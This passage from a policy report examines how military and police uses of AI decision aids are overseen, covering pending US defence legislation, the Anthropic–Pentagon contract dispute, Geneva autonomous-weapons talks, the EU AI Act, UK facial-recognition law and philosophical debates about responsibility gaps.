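None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. The Senate fell short of the votes needed to begin debate on its own bill that month, and it had not tried again by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that parts of the bill were still in doubt in early December.

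If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the work starts again under Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Reed, who co-wrote the text that the Senate clause largely follows, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Adam Smith, in line to chair its House counterpart, says oversight will be his party's top priority there and wants to bring back an investigations subcommittee. A chair can call witnesses and push for documents, so September's requests may soon be harder to ignore.

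### Oversight by contract: the Anthropic dispute

For a few months in 2026, the most visible limits on American military AI came from a supplier, Anthropic. Its terms for Claude ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. In his January AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put a standard clause allowing "any lawful use" in AI contracts, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept it.

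Each side had a serious argument. The Pentagon objected that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights, and a commander does need to know that a tool will keep working during an operation. Anthropic argued that the law may permit uses for which the software isn't fit. The engineers who built a model can often judge this better than the officials who buy it.

Anthropic refused the clause in late February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on its systems. The label can also force other military contractors to stop using the product in their defence work. Other suppliers have probably noticed that the penalty went well beyond losing one contract.

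Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March, one in California and one in Washington, alleging unlawful retaliation. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case. Both cases were still open in early June, and MeriTalk reported that Hegseth had turned down the company's request to reconsider. The early rulings concern how the government punished Anthropic, so they don't establish how far a supplier may restrict military use.

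The outcome matters less for decision aids than the publicity suggests. Even if Anthropic had won every point, its two limits would have allowed analysts to use Claude to help choose targets, provided that a person approved the attack. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces did this in the Iran campaign, with Claude inside Maven helping to identify priority targets and select munitions.

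OpenAI's experience suggests that the quarrel was partly about who gets to interpret the limits. In July the company said that its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last limit could cover some decision aids if "automated" includes decisions that an officer approves in a few seconds. But the company and the Pentagon would have to agree on that reading, and the Pentagon can replace a supplier that objects. Outsiders can't see how OpenAI and the Pentagon apply the contracts on classified networks.

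### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN vote the previous month. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to the Turkish news outlet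 Anews. Both descriptions seem fair, because states have agreed to develop an instrument, but the result in 2028 could be a set of non-binding recommendations.

Even a strong treaty would largely exclude decision aids. The experts' working definition covers weapons that work without a person intervening, and Maven falls outside it because someone must approve each attack. There are practical reasons for this limit, since states have already struggled to agree on weapons, and a treaty that covered every program used to plan an attack might have to include maps and spreadsheets.

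The drawback is that a state could escape the rules by adding an approval button. For example, the owner of a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself could change the software to give an operator three seconds to press "approve". If the treaty accepts any approval as human intervention, the drone would then count as a weapon with a decision aid, although the operator can't check anything in that time. The experts could close this gap by specifying what the person must know and be able to do.

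### The UN exchanges and the REAIM summits

Broader talks do include decision aids. In June 2026, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI, which the UN General Assembly had arranged in resolution 80/58. The discussions could cover anything from logistics to targeting. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch focused on software that helps people decide whom to attack rather than on autonomous weapons. Because the exchanges are informal, they let states compare positions but can't impose rules.

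The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) similarly cover military AI in general. The Netherlands hosted one in 2023, South Korea in 2024 and Spain in February 2026. In the summit declarations, states call for human responsibility, testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. Human Rights Watch criticises such texts for using the abstract term "responsibility" when states already have specific legal duties. The declarations have probably helped officials from different countries use the same terms, which is useful preparation for rules, but they don't constrain anyone. The EU's AI Act is binding but exempts military uses.

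After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Almost every decision aid already meets the condition as Bessent put it, and so would the 20-second checks that Abraham's sources described for Lavender.

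### Whether existing law is enough

The United States has long argued in Geneva that international humanitarian law already governs new weapons. Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan and carry out an attack, whatever tools they use. On this view, states should apply those rules better and share good practice, and new prohibitions might rule out technology that would spare civilians, for example by spotting a bus that a tired analyst has missed.

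The ICRC agrees that existing law applies, but thinks it doesn't set clear enough limits on autonomous weapons. It wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. An operator who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't reliably comply with the rules of distinction or proportionality. Governments also interpret the general rules so differently that each can claim to be following them.

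The American argument is stronger for decision aids than for autonomous weapons, because an identifiable person still has to apply the law to each attack. The ICRC's call for a treaty does not cover decision aids either, though it advises commanders not to rely on one system's output, which suggests stricter practice. The law requires *feasible* precautions, and the harder question is what counts as feasible once software has sped up targeting. A commander with 1,000 targets to strike on the first day might say that nobody could feasibly check each one against a recent image.

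Human Rights Watch replies that a force can't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. That seems right when the force could have waited, as with a building that had stood for years, but it is less clear when the target is a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. A court or inquiry could judge each case under existing law, but it would need records of what the staff saw and how long they had. No international rule obliges a state to keep those records or hand them over.

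## Who oversees police decision aids

Police forces answer to more outsiders than armed forces do. Courts, data protection regulators, local politicians and defence lawyers can all ask how an officer came to suspect someone. Most of their powers are older than the software, and they vary a good deal between countries. It helps to compare them by asking whether the police disclose that they use a tool, whether anyone independent has tested it, whether the person affected can contest the result, and whether anybody can stop the police from using it.

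### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems, and does not regulate most other software.

One ban covers software that relies solely on profiling or character traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means evaluating someone by automated analysis of personal data, such as an address, debts or a type of car. Police may still use software to help an officer assess a person whom objective, verifiable facts already link to a crime. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, because a force with a list like Chicago's could argue that it went beyond profiling by also using arrest records. Software that ranks streets instead of people is mostly outside the ban.

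The Act also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass its own law allowing these uses. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

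British practice is much looser than the EU's. Fixed facial-recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Some of those suspects were wanted for rape or kidnap. Police in the EU could get approval to look for them in this way, but probably not to scan a high street for everyone on a broad watchlist.

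The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes facial recognition and tools that estimate someone's risk of offending or of becoming a victim. It also covers software that judges the reliability of evidence, profiles suspects or prioritises emergency calls. Spain's VioGén would be on the list if its formula counts as AI, but that is debatable because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Report-writing software isn't clearly on the list, although an invented sentence in a police report can do as much harm as a wrong risk score.

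Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check accuracy and build in record keeping. For most police tools, the supplier assesses its own compliance. Police must register their use of these tools in a non-public section of an EU database.

#### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something overseers must remain aware of.

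Awareness is a modest requirement, and a supplier could comply with Article 14 without measuring how many errors reviewers catch.

Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match from facial recognition or other remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate. These authorities are the main users of the technology, so a government could remove the safeguard from most of the cases it was meant for. The rule would also help little if both people looked at the same blurry picture, as the Detroit case shows.

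#### What applies now

The bans on prediction from profiling alone and on most live facial recognition have applied since February 2025, along with a ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay covers Article 14, the two-person check, the database entries and the rules on searching stored images for a face. As passed in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so some police tools may not have to meet these duties for years.

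The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force buys software that an army already uses, only the police version has to comply. The Act could therefore require human oversight of a list of suspicious people produced for the police, but not of the same list produced for the army.

### Data protection, equality and the *Bridges* case

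England and Wales have no statute specifically for police AI. Police forces must follow general laws, mainly the Data Protection Act 2018, the Equality Act 2010 and the Human Rights Act 1998. In the most important judgment, the court applied all three to facial recognition.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after it used its cameras near him while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had not adequately assessed the risks to people's data. It had also never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court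 held that this did not excuse the force from that duty.

The court did not ban facial recognition, and it rejected Bridges's argument that scanning him had been disproportionate. South Wales Police rewrote its policies and resumed using the technology. The judgment therefore helps to stop badly governed use, but a force can meet much of what it requires by writing better rules for itself.

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments British courts must take into account, went further in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify and arrest a man who had travelled on the underground with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live systems.

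In *R v Gibson*, a British case decided in September 2026, an offender sentenced to 44 months in prison appealed partly on the ground that prosecutors had relied on a victim's statement that an officer had written with Copilot, a generative AI tool. Dolan and Hill report that the officer had asked for a statement that met the "higher harm category for sentencing". The Court of Appeal condemned the practice. The defence could raise the issue only because it had learned how the officer produced the statement.

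### What the 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on fully automated police decisions. Previously, police could make a significant decision this way only if another law authorised it. They now have more freedom, though the limits are tighter for sensitive data such as biometrics. Police must normally tell the person affected about the decision and let them object, contest it and have a human step in. They can delay these safeguards to avoid obstructing an investigation if a human reconsiders the decision afterwards.

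Most decision aids fall outside these safeguards because an officer formally decides. The Act's test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", but it sets no minimum standard of checking. If an officer approves a match after a two-second glance, a lawyer could argue that the decision was really automated. The UK government has promised that PoliceAI will train officers to "critically evaluate outputs".

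The 2025 Act also ended the duty to log why an officer looked up or disclosed a record. The system must still log when it happened and, where possible, who did it. The government argued that a dishonest officer would invent a reason anyway. That is a fair point about misconduct, but the reasons honest officers log also help outsiders work out how an innocent person became a suspect.

### Inspectors, auditors and local politicians

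The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can order a force to stop using personal data unlawfully, but so far it has mostly worked by agreement. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that its consensual audits of five forces generally found a documented legal basis, but that significant improvements were needed. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* counts 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 fully and 14 in part. Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" assurance rating for searches of stored images, partly because it had no policy for using the Police National Database in this way.

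The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found similar gaps in November 2026. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match, according to its report *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. Inspectors also found custody pictures that forces should have deleted. HMICFRS made 16 recommendations but can't force a chief constable to carry them out.

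Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a Home Office survey of users, published alongside the inspection. About a third of officers surveyed did not know that a facial recognition match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on the technology in the past year. Only 13 per cent of eligible users answered, and those who did may well be more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the true figures could be worse.

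Chief constables answer to elected police and crime commissioners, whom the government plans to abolish. All chief constables have signed a covenant on responsible AI, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). They should "pay due regard" to its principles, which is weaker than having to follow them.

London Assembly member Marina Ahmad says the Metropolitan Police has an "impressive and substantial" set of internal rules, LBC reports. She objects that the force wrote the rules itself and can relax them at any time, while outside bodies can "rarely compel or halt" it. Merseyside Police has avoided facial recognition because of concerns about some 300,000 mugshots, according to Biometric Update, but its next chief constable could reverse that decision.

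### The promised facial recognition law

On 4 November 2026 the government promised a specific law that would let police use live facial recognition in an area only if they had intelligence that wanted people may be there. Police would also have to use the technology proportionately. An independent body would have to test systems for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would replace several existing ones and help write a statutory code of practice.

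According to the Home Office, the watchdog could in "extreme cases" take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction against a police force. This is weaker than the power to pause deployments that Biometric Update describes. A judge would make the final decision, and the cameras could presumably keep running until the hearing. The watchdog would still be an improvement, because no existing body has the specific job of asking a court to halt police use of these tools.

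The framework covers "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies", according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Parliament could add other technologies later, but unless it does, software that scores domestic abusers, summarises evidence or drafts statements will probably remain outside the framework, even though the invented football match and the *Gibson* statement both came from a chatbot.

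William Webster, the government's independent commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asks which safeguards Parliament will put in the law, what necessity and proportionality will mean in practice, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached", and wants the government to stop expanding the technology until the law is ready. When Webster wrote, on 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament, so the extra camera vans are likely to arrive before the new law.

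### The register that was due in autumn

PoliceAI has promised a public register of the AI that police forces use, and is developing it with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. In June the NPCC expected a first version in the autumn, but none had appeared by mid-November 2026.

The register should show what each tool does, why the police use it, what risks they have identified and how they reduce them. According to the Home Office factsheet, it will also describe how forces checked whether a tool was reliable. The Home Office doesn't promise in the factsheet that the register will include error rates or full test results, which an outsider would need to judge whether those checks worked.

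The register may also be incomplete. Officials expect it to allow the same exemptions as freedom of information law, which can protect investigations, national security and commercial interests. The government "expects" every chief constable to fill it in and says it "will act" if they don't, but no law requires them to. Statewatch's *England and Wales* concludes that completing it will be voluntary.

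The academic Probable Futures project found 27 AI tools in active use by police, prosecutors, prisons and probation services, and another 27 in trials, Statewatch reports. Including experiments and uses whose status was unclear, it mapped 70. About 40 per cent used generative AI for at least one task. There are probably more, because the project could find only publicly disclosed uses. Most of its entries have nothing to do with faces, unlike the technology the new law covers. Its recommendations include independent national testing of tools other than facial recognition, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*.

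### PoliceAI's two jobs

PoliceAI both promotes AI and assures its quality. The Home Office, which has promised to save six million hours, sets PoliceAI's yearly objectives through a grant. PoliceAI's director answers to the home secretary through the College of Policing. Andy Marsh, who heads the College, wants PoliceAI to test tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire through policing", according to Statewatch.

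Combining the jobs has advantages. The testers can get access to police data, learn quickly what goes wrong in daily use and make sure forces hear about it. Forty-three forces could not each do this well separately. PoliceAI has also shown that it can be cautious. In June, its head told forces to pause some uses of generative AI.

However, a tester who reports to the people responsible for a national rollout has a reason to call a poor result promising and ask for another trial. The law reform charity JUSTICE welcomes PoliceAI in its *Policing White Paper* (2026) but argues that PoliceAI must be independent and publish evaluations and impact assessments as well as a register. Publishing every test result, including those for tools that PoliceAI rejects, would be an easy way to reduce the conflict of interest, though it would not remove it.

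Forces also differ in how clearly they tell officers what is allowed. In October the IOPC, which investigates complaints against the police, warned that poor AI policies could lead officers to commit misconduct without knowing it. It had two investigations into alleged gross misconduct under way.

### American federal, state and city rules

The main federal rules come from M-25-21, an April 2025 White House memo that binds agencies such as the FBI and ICE but not local police. It defines AI as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, and it presumes that many law-enforcement uses qualify. Agencies must test such tools before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. Since April 2026 they have had to stop using tools that don't comply, unless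 a senior official grants a waiver. Agencies also publish yearly lists of their AI, with exceptions for sensitive uses.

These requirements are fairly demanding, but the agencies mostly enforce them on themselves. National security systems are exempt, and a president can withdraw a memo without a vote in Congress. An agency might also argue that a face match is only a lead and therefore not a "principal basis" for an arrest, which would have been technically correct but misleading in Robert Williams's case.

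About 15 states had passed laws on police facial recognition by the end of 2024. Virginia requires an algorithm to score at least 98 per cent for correct matches in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory. Few other places require an independent test before police can use a tool, although a high score in a laboratory doesn't guarantee good results on blurry footage from shop cameras. Maryland limits searches to certain crimes and forbids police to rely on a match alone for probable cause. Montana generally requires a warrant.

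San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston and other cities followed. Some cities also require council approval before police buy any surveillance technology. These are the clearest cases where elected officials outside the police can stop a tool. But a city controls only its own police. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them.

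No American register covers all of this. StateScoop reports that a laboratory at Georgetown University has started to track where police, courts and prisons use AI. Probable Futures does similar work in Britain.

#### AI-drafted reports in California

California's law on AI-written police reports (SB 524) took effect in January 2026. Officers who use AI to write any part of a report must disclose this in the report and name the program. They must also sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings the software drew on.

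The requirement to keep the draft is the most useful part, because it lets a defence lawyer compare the draft, the recording and the final text. If the software added a threat that never happened and the officer deleted it, the draft shows that the officer read carefully. If the threat is still in the final report, the comparison shows where it came from. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to keep its original drafts, so the law required a change in how the product worked. Utah's simpler rule requires a disclaimer and the officer's confirmation.

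SB 524 does not require anyone to test whether the software is accurate, so a California police department could buy it without running a trial like Manchester's.

### What defendants are told

In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to give defendants evidence that is favourable to them and material to guilt or punishment. Courts disagree about how this rule applies to software. In Florida, police identified Willie Lynch as a drug seller using a photograph and a facial recognition search that returned pictures of several people. He asked for the other pictures, but in 2018 an appeals court refused because he had not shown that they would have changed the outcome of his case, which he could not do without seeing them.

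A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a robbery case. It ordered prosecutors to hand over information about the facial recognition system, including its error rates and the other candidates it had returned. The New Jersey approach seems better, because a second face that resembles the thief just as closely is evidence that somebody else may have committed the robbery.

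Either approach helps only if the defence knows about the search. The *Washington Post* found in 2024 that police often left facial recognition out of their reports and wrote, for example, that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". Maryland and Washington State now require prosecutors to tell defendants if police used facial recognition.

Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, tells departments that use AI to write reports to be ready for three questions: who wrote the report, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the department can prove how it was made. Police1 adds that the Chicago immigration case, in which a judge criticised an agent's use of ChatGPT, set no binding rule. An appeals court later vacated the judge's order after the dispute became moot.

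English prosecutors have a similar duty to disclose material that might undermine their case or help the defence, though the duty doesn't mention AI. Thorne lists what a defence lawyer might ask for, including what the officer entered into the software, what it produced and what the officer changed. He also describes a Derbyshire detective under criminal investigation over claims that AI was used to produce case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Nobody has been charged, but several rape convictions are under review. Without a saved record of the prompts, it may be impossible to establish what happened.

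### The four questions compared

| | Is use disclosed? | Is testing independent? | Can the person contest it? | Can anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, now | Regulators must hear of live facial recognition | The Act does not yet require it | Through complaints and courts | Regulators and courts, for banned uses |
| EU, from December 2027 | In a database closed to the public | Mostly the supplier's own assessment | Right to an explanation, with exceptions | Regulators can order a tool's withdrawal |
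| England and Wales, now | Unevenly | Mainly for facial recognition | In court, if the person finds out | The force, the ICO or a court |
| England and Wales, planned | In a register with exemptions | Required for bias in biometric tools | Not yet clear | A court, at the watchdog's request |
| US federal agencies | In public lists, with exceptions | Agencies run or arrange most of it | Through appeals, where appropriate | The agency or a court |
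| US states and cities | By law in some places | Rarely required | Depends on the state and the judge | Courts, legislatures and some councils |

The third column of answers is the hardest to improve, because most people flagged by software never go to court. A driver stopped for ten minutes would spend far more time on a complaint than she lost at the roadside. Independent testing and a regulator that can stop the use of a tool matter most for people like her, because neither depends on her knowing what happened.

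### The police case for proportionate oversight

Police leaders generally accept the need for rules but want them proportionate to risk. A program that blurs faces in a video shouldn't need the same approval as one that picks people out of a crowd. Ben Russell, the national policing lead for facial recognition, applies the same idea to watchlists. In LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, he argues for sharing pictures between London and Manchester when teams from the two cities play each other. He would not add wanted people from Devon, because that would be disproportionate and unlikely to help.

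The principle is sound, and the EU Act is based on it. But it is hard to decide which tools are low-risk, since even software that looks clerical can affect the outcome of a case. Forces that classify their own tools will be tempted to put most of them in the category with the least oversight.

Police also point out that people make mistakes without software. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to roughly two-thirds of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned, according to the Innocence Project, which represents wrongly convicted people. In England and Wales, about seven in ten stops and searches lead to no further action. Facial recognition can also spare people some intrusion, because HMICFRS notes that detectives now have less need to publish a suspect's picture in the media, where thousands of people may see it.

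This is a good argument against banning a tool merely because it errs, but a weaker one against testing it, because only a test can show whether officers make fewer mistakes with the tool than without it. British forces run more than 300,000 searches of stored images a year, yet inspectors found that the forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements", according to Biometric Update. A fault in a national algorithm can also affect every force that uses it, whereas one officer's poor judgement affects the cases that officer handles.

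## Who is responsible for a decision made with a machine

When an officer acts on a wrong recommendation, the people who built the tool, kept the records, bought the software and approved the action may all have contributed to the mistake. "Who is responsible?" can mean who deserves blame, who must explain what happened or who must pay for it, and the answers can differ. A police force may owe an innocent man compensation even if every officer behaved sensibly, and an officer may deserve blame for a careless approval that happened to harm nobody.

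### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines can leave nobody to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) assumes that we can fairly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely. An ordinary product's instructions, or common knowledge, settle who had control. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

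Matthias then argues that a machine that keeps learning after delivery breaks this arrangement, because neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. In one of his examples, a lift system that has adapted to an office tower's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody can justly be held responsible.

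Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the premise that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and looks for someone to hold responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the risk, and an autonomous machine can make choices that they did not foresee. The officer who sent the aircraft did not control its choice of target. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

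Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, separates Sparrow's argument from practical worries, such as the spread of the weapons or their abuse by governments. If Sparrow is right, even careful use of such weapons would be wrong.

### When a person gives the approval

Sparrow accepts that decision aids avoid the dilemma about responsibility for now, because a person still chooses to attack, but he expects the speed of combat to force people out of that decision. He also thinks a version of the problem remains even when a person decides. A fighter pilot may have to rely on a display that marks other aircraft as friend or foe, and Sparrow asks whether we can still blame the pilot for an attack if the display is wrong.

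A pilot misled by software is in much the same position as a detective whose informant lied. If the detective had good reason to trust the informant, we blame the informant instead. Software can't take the blame, but usually some person is at fault for skipping a test, ignoring a warning or letting a record go out of date. A true gap in responsibility appears only when everyone acted reasonably and the result was still wrong, as can happen with a sound medical test. Sparrow accepts that war involves accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to find someone responsible, and nobody has shown that decision aids typically do this.

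Matthias's argument is also weaker for a model that stays fixed during use, since a force can test it thoroughly first. A machine can be useful even if an expert verifies every output, because checking can be far easier than searching. Finding one truck in a week of video takes many hours, while confirming that it is a truck takes seconds. Matthias overlooks this in a footnote, where he rejects such verification because with enough experts nobody would need the machine. His point is stronger when a machine infers from phone records that a man is a militant, because properly checking that claim may take as long as an ordinary investigation.

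Others think military organisation leaves no gap in responsibility, even for autonomous weapons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do.

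These replies work well for explanation and compensation, which an army can provide whoever was at fault, but less well for blame. A general who volunteers to answer for thousands of strikes doesn't become guilty of a mistake she had no way to discover, and she risks little by making the promise if nobody enforces it.

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but doubts that we should worry about them. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* replies that it makes no sense to recognise such a gap and remain indifferent to it. That seems right, at least for civilian deaths. A family can reasonably demand an inquiry and compensation even if no individual did wrong.

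### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, describes a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame for the actions of a system they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The only criminal punishment went to Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

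*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) applies Elish's idea to military decision aids. Bode warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful" and still look like the main decision-maker when something goes wrong. In her view, people and software shape decisions together at many stages, so those assigning responsibility should look beyond the final approval. But an organisation that spreads responsibility very widely can make it easy for everyone to escape it.

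The most junior person involved doesn't always take the blame. The invented football match contributed to the departure of West Midlands' chief constable, and the city of Detroit, not the detective, paid Robert Williams's settlement. Who gets blamed probably depends largely on who investigates. An organisation that investigates itself has a reason to stop at the person who used the machine, while an outside inspector can trace the error to more senior staff.

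### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for control. *Tracking* means that the whole system, including its users and their organisation, responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. *Tracing* means that at least one of those people understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

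In a hypothetical case, software recommends an air strike on a warehouse that its records list as a rocket store. The major who approves strikes sees a picture, a label and a confidence score, and has five minutes to decide. A charity moved into the warehouse last month and told the force's liaison office.

The system meets the tracking condition only if the charity's message can change the outcome. If the liaison office's list feeds into the software, or the major has to consult it, the message can stop the strike. If the message stays in an inbox that isn't connected to the software, the software would recommend the same strike whether the building held rockets or flour. The major's approval doesn't fix this, since she would see the same screen in both cases.

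Tracing depends on what people understand. If the major knows that the software ignores the liaison list, and she has the time and authority to check it, the error traces to her. If nobody told her, it may trace to a superior who set the five-minute limit and knew what the software left out. If nobody understood what it left out, the tracing condition fails, even though the major's name is in the log, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. A commander who puts a tool into use without finding out what it ignores is still at fault for carelessness.

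The two conditions don't specify how much understanding or responsiveness is enough, so they are better for finding faults in a system than for certifying that it is acceptable. A system can also faithfully track the reasons of a commander who cares little about civilians. Campaigners have proposed more concrete tests. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, for example, asks for enough time to deliberate about the target and a way to abort the attack quickly.

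### What a commander may rely on

In law, a commander's responsibility depends on what it was reasonable to believe at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish defence policymakers, traces this idea to the Nuremberg trial of General Lothar Rendulic, whose troops devastated northern Norway as they retreated. The judges acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed, on the information he had, that the destruction was necessary. In the later *Galić* case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

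A commander may rely on software much as they would on a human analyst, but may not ignore other available information. Trabucco and Larsen add that a commander who reasonably doubts a tool's reliability must stop using it, even if strategic directives require it. They conclude that an Israeli commander couldn't escape responsibility for civilian deaths by pointing to a recommendation from Gospel. They want Denmark to tell its commanders how each system performed in testing and what risks it carries, because nobody can judge whether to trust a tool without knowing how it performs.

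They also expect people to demand more certainty as the tools improve. If most headquarters come to use software that spots schools, a commander who attacks without it may have to explain why.

### War crimes and negligence

An attack can break the laws of war without being a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge. A person is guilty of attacking civilians only if he means to attack them, and of a disproportionate attack only if he knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. ICC judges have generally read the statute as excluding *recklessness*, or consciously taking an unjustified risk. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as enough to convict someone of unlawfully attacking civilians. An officer who carelessly trusts a wrong label believes that the target is military, so he probably lacks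 the state of mind that either court would require.

Responsibility is harder to judge when an officer approves many targets. If he approves attacks on 100 people whom software has marked as fighters, and he knows that it is wrong about one in ten, the chance that all 100 are fighters is about 1 in 38,000, assuming that the errors are independent. He can believe that each person is probably a fighter and still be almost certain that some are civilians. Prosecutors normally have to prove what someone knew about a particular attack. A court might decide that an officer who keeps approving attacks with this knowledge has accepted the civilian deaths, but no international court seems to have ruled on such a case.

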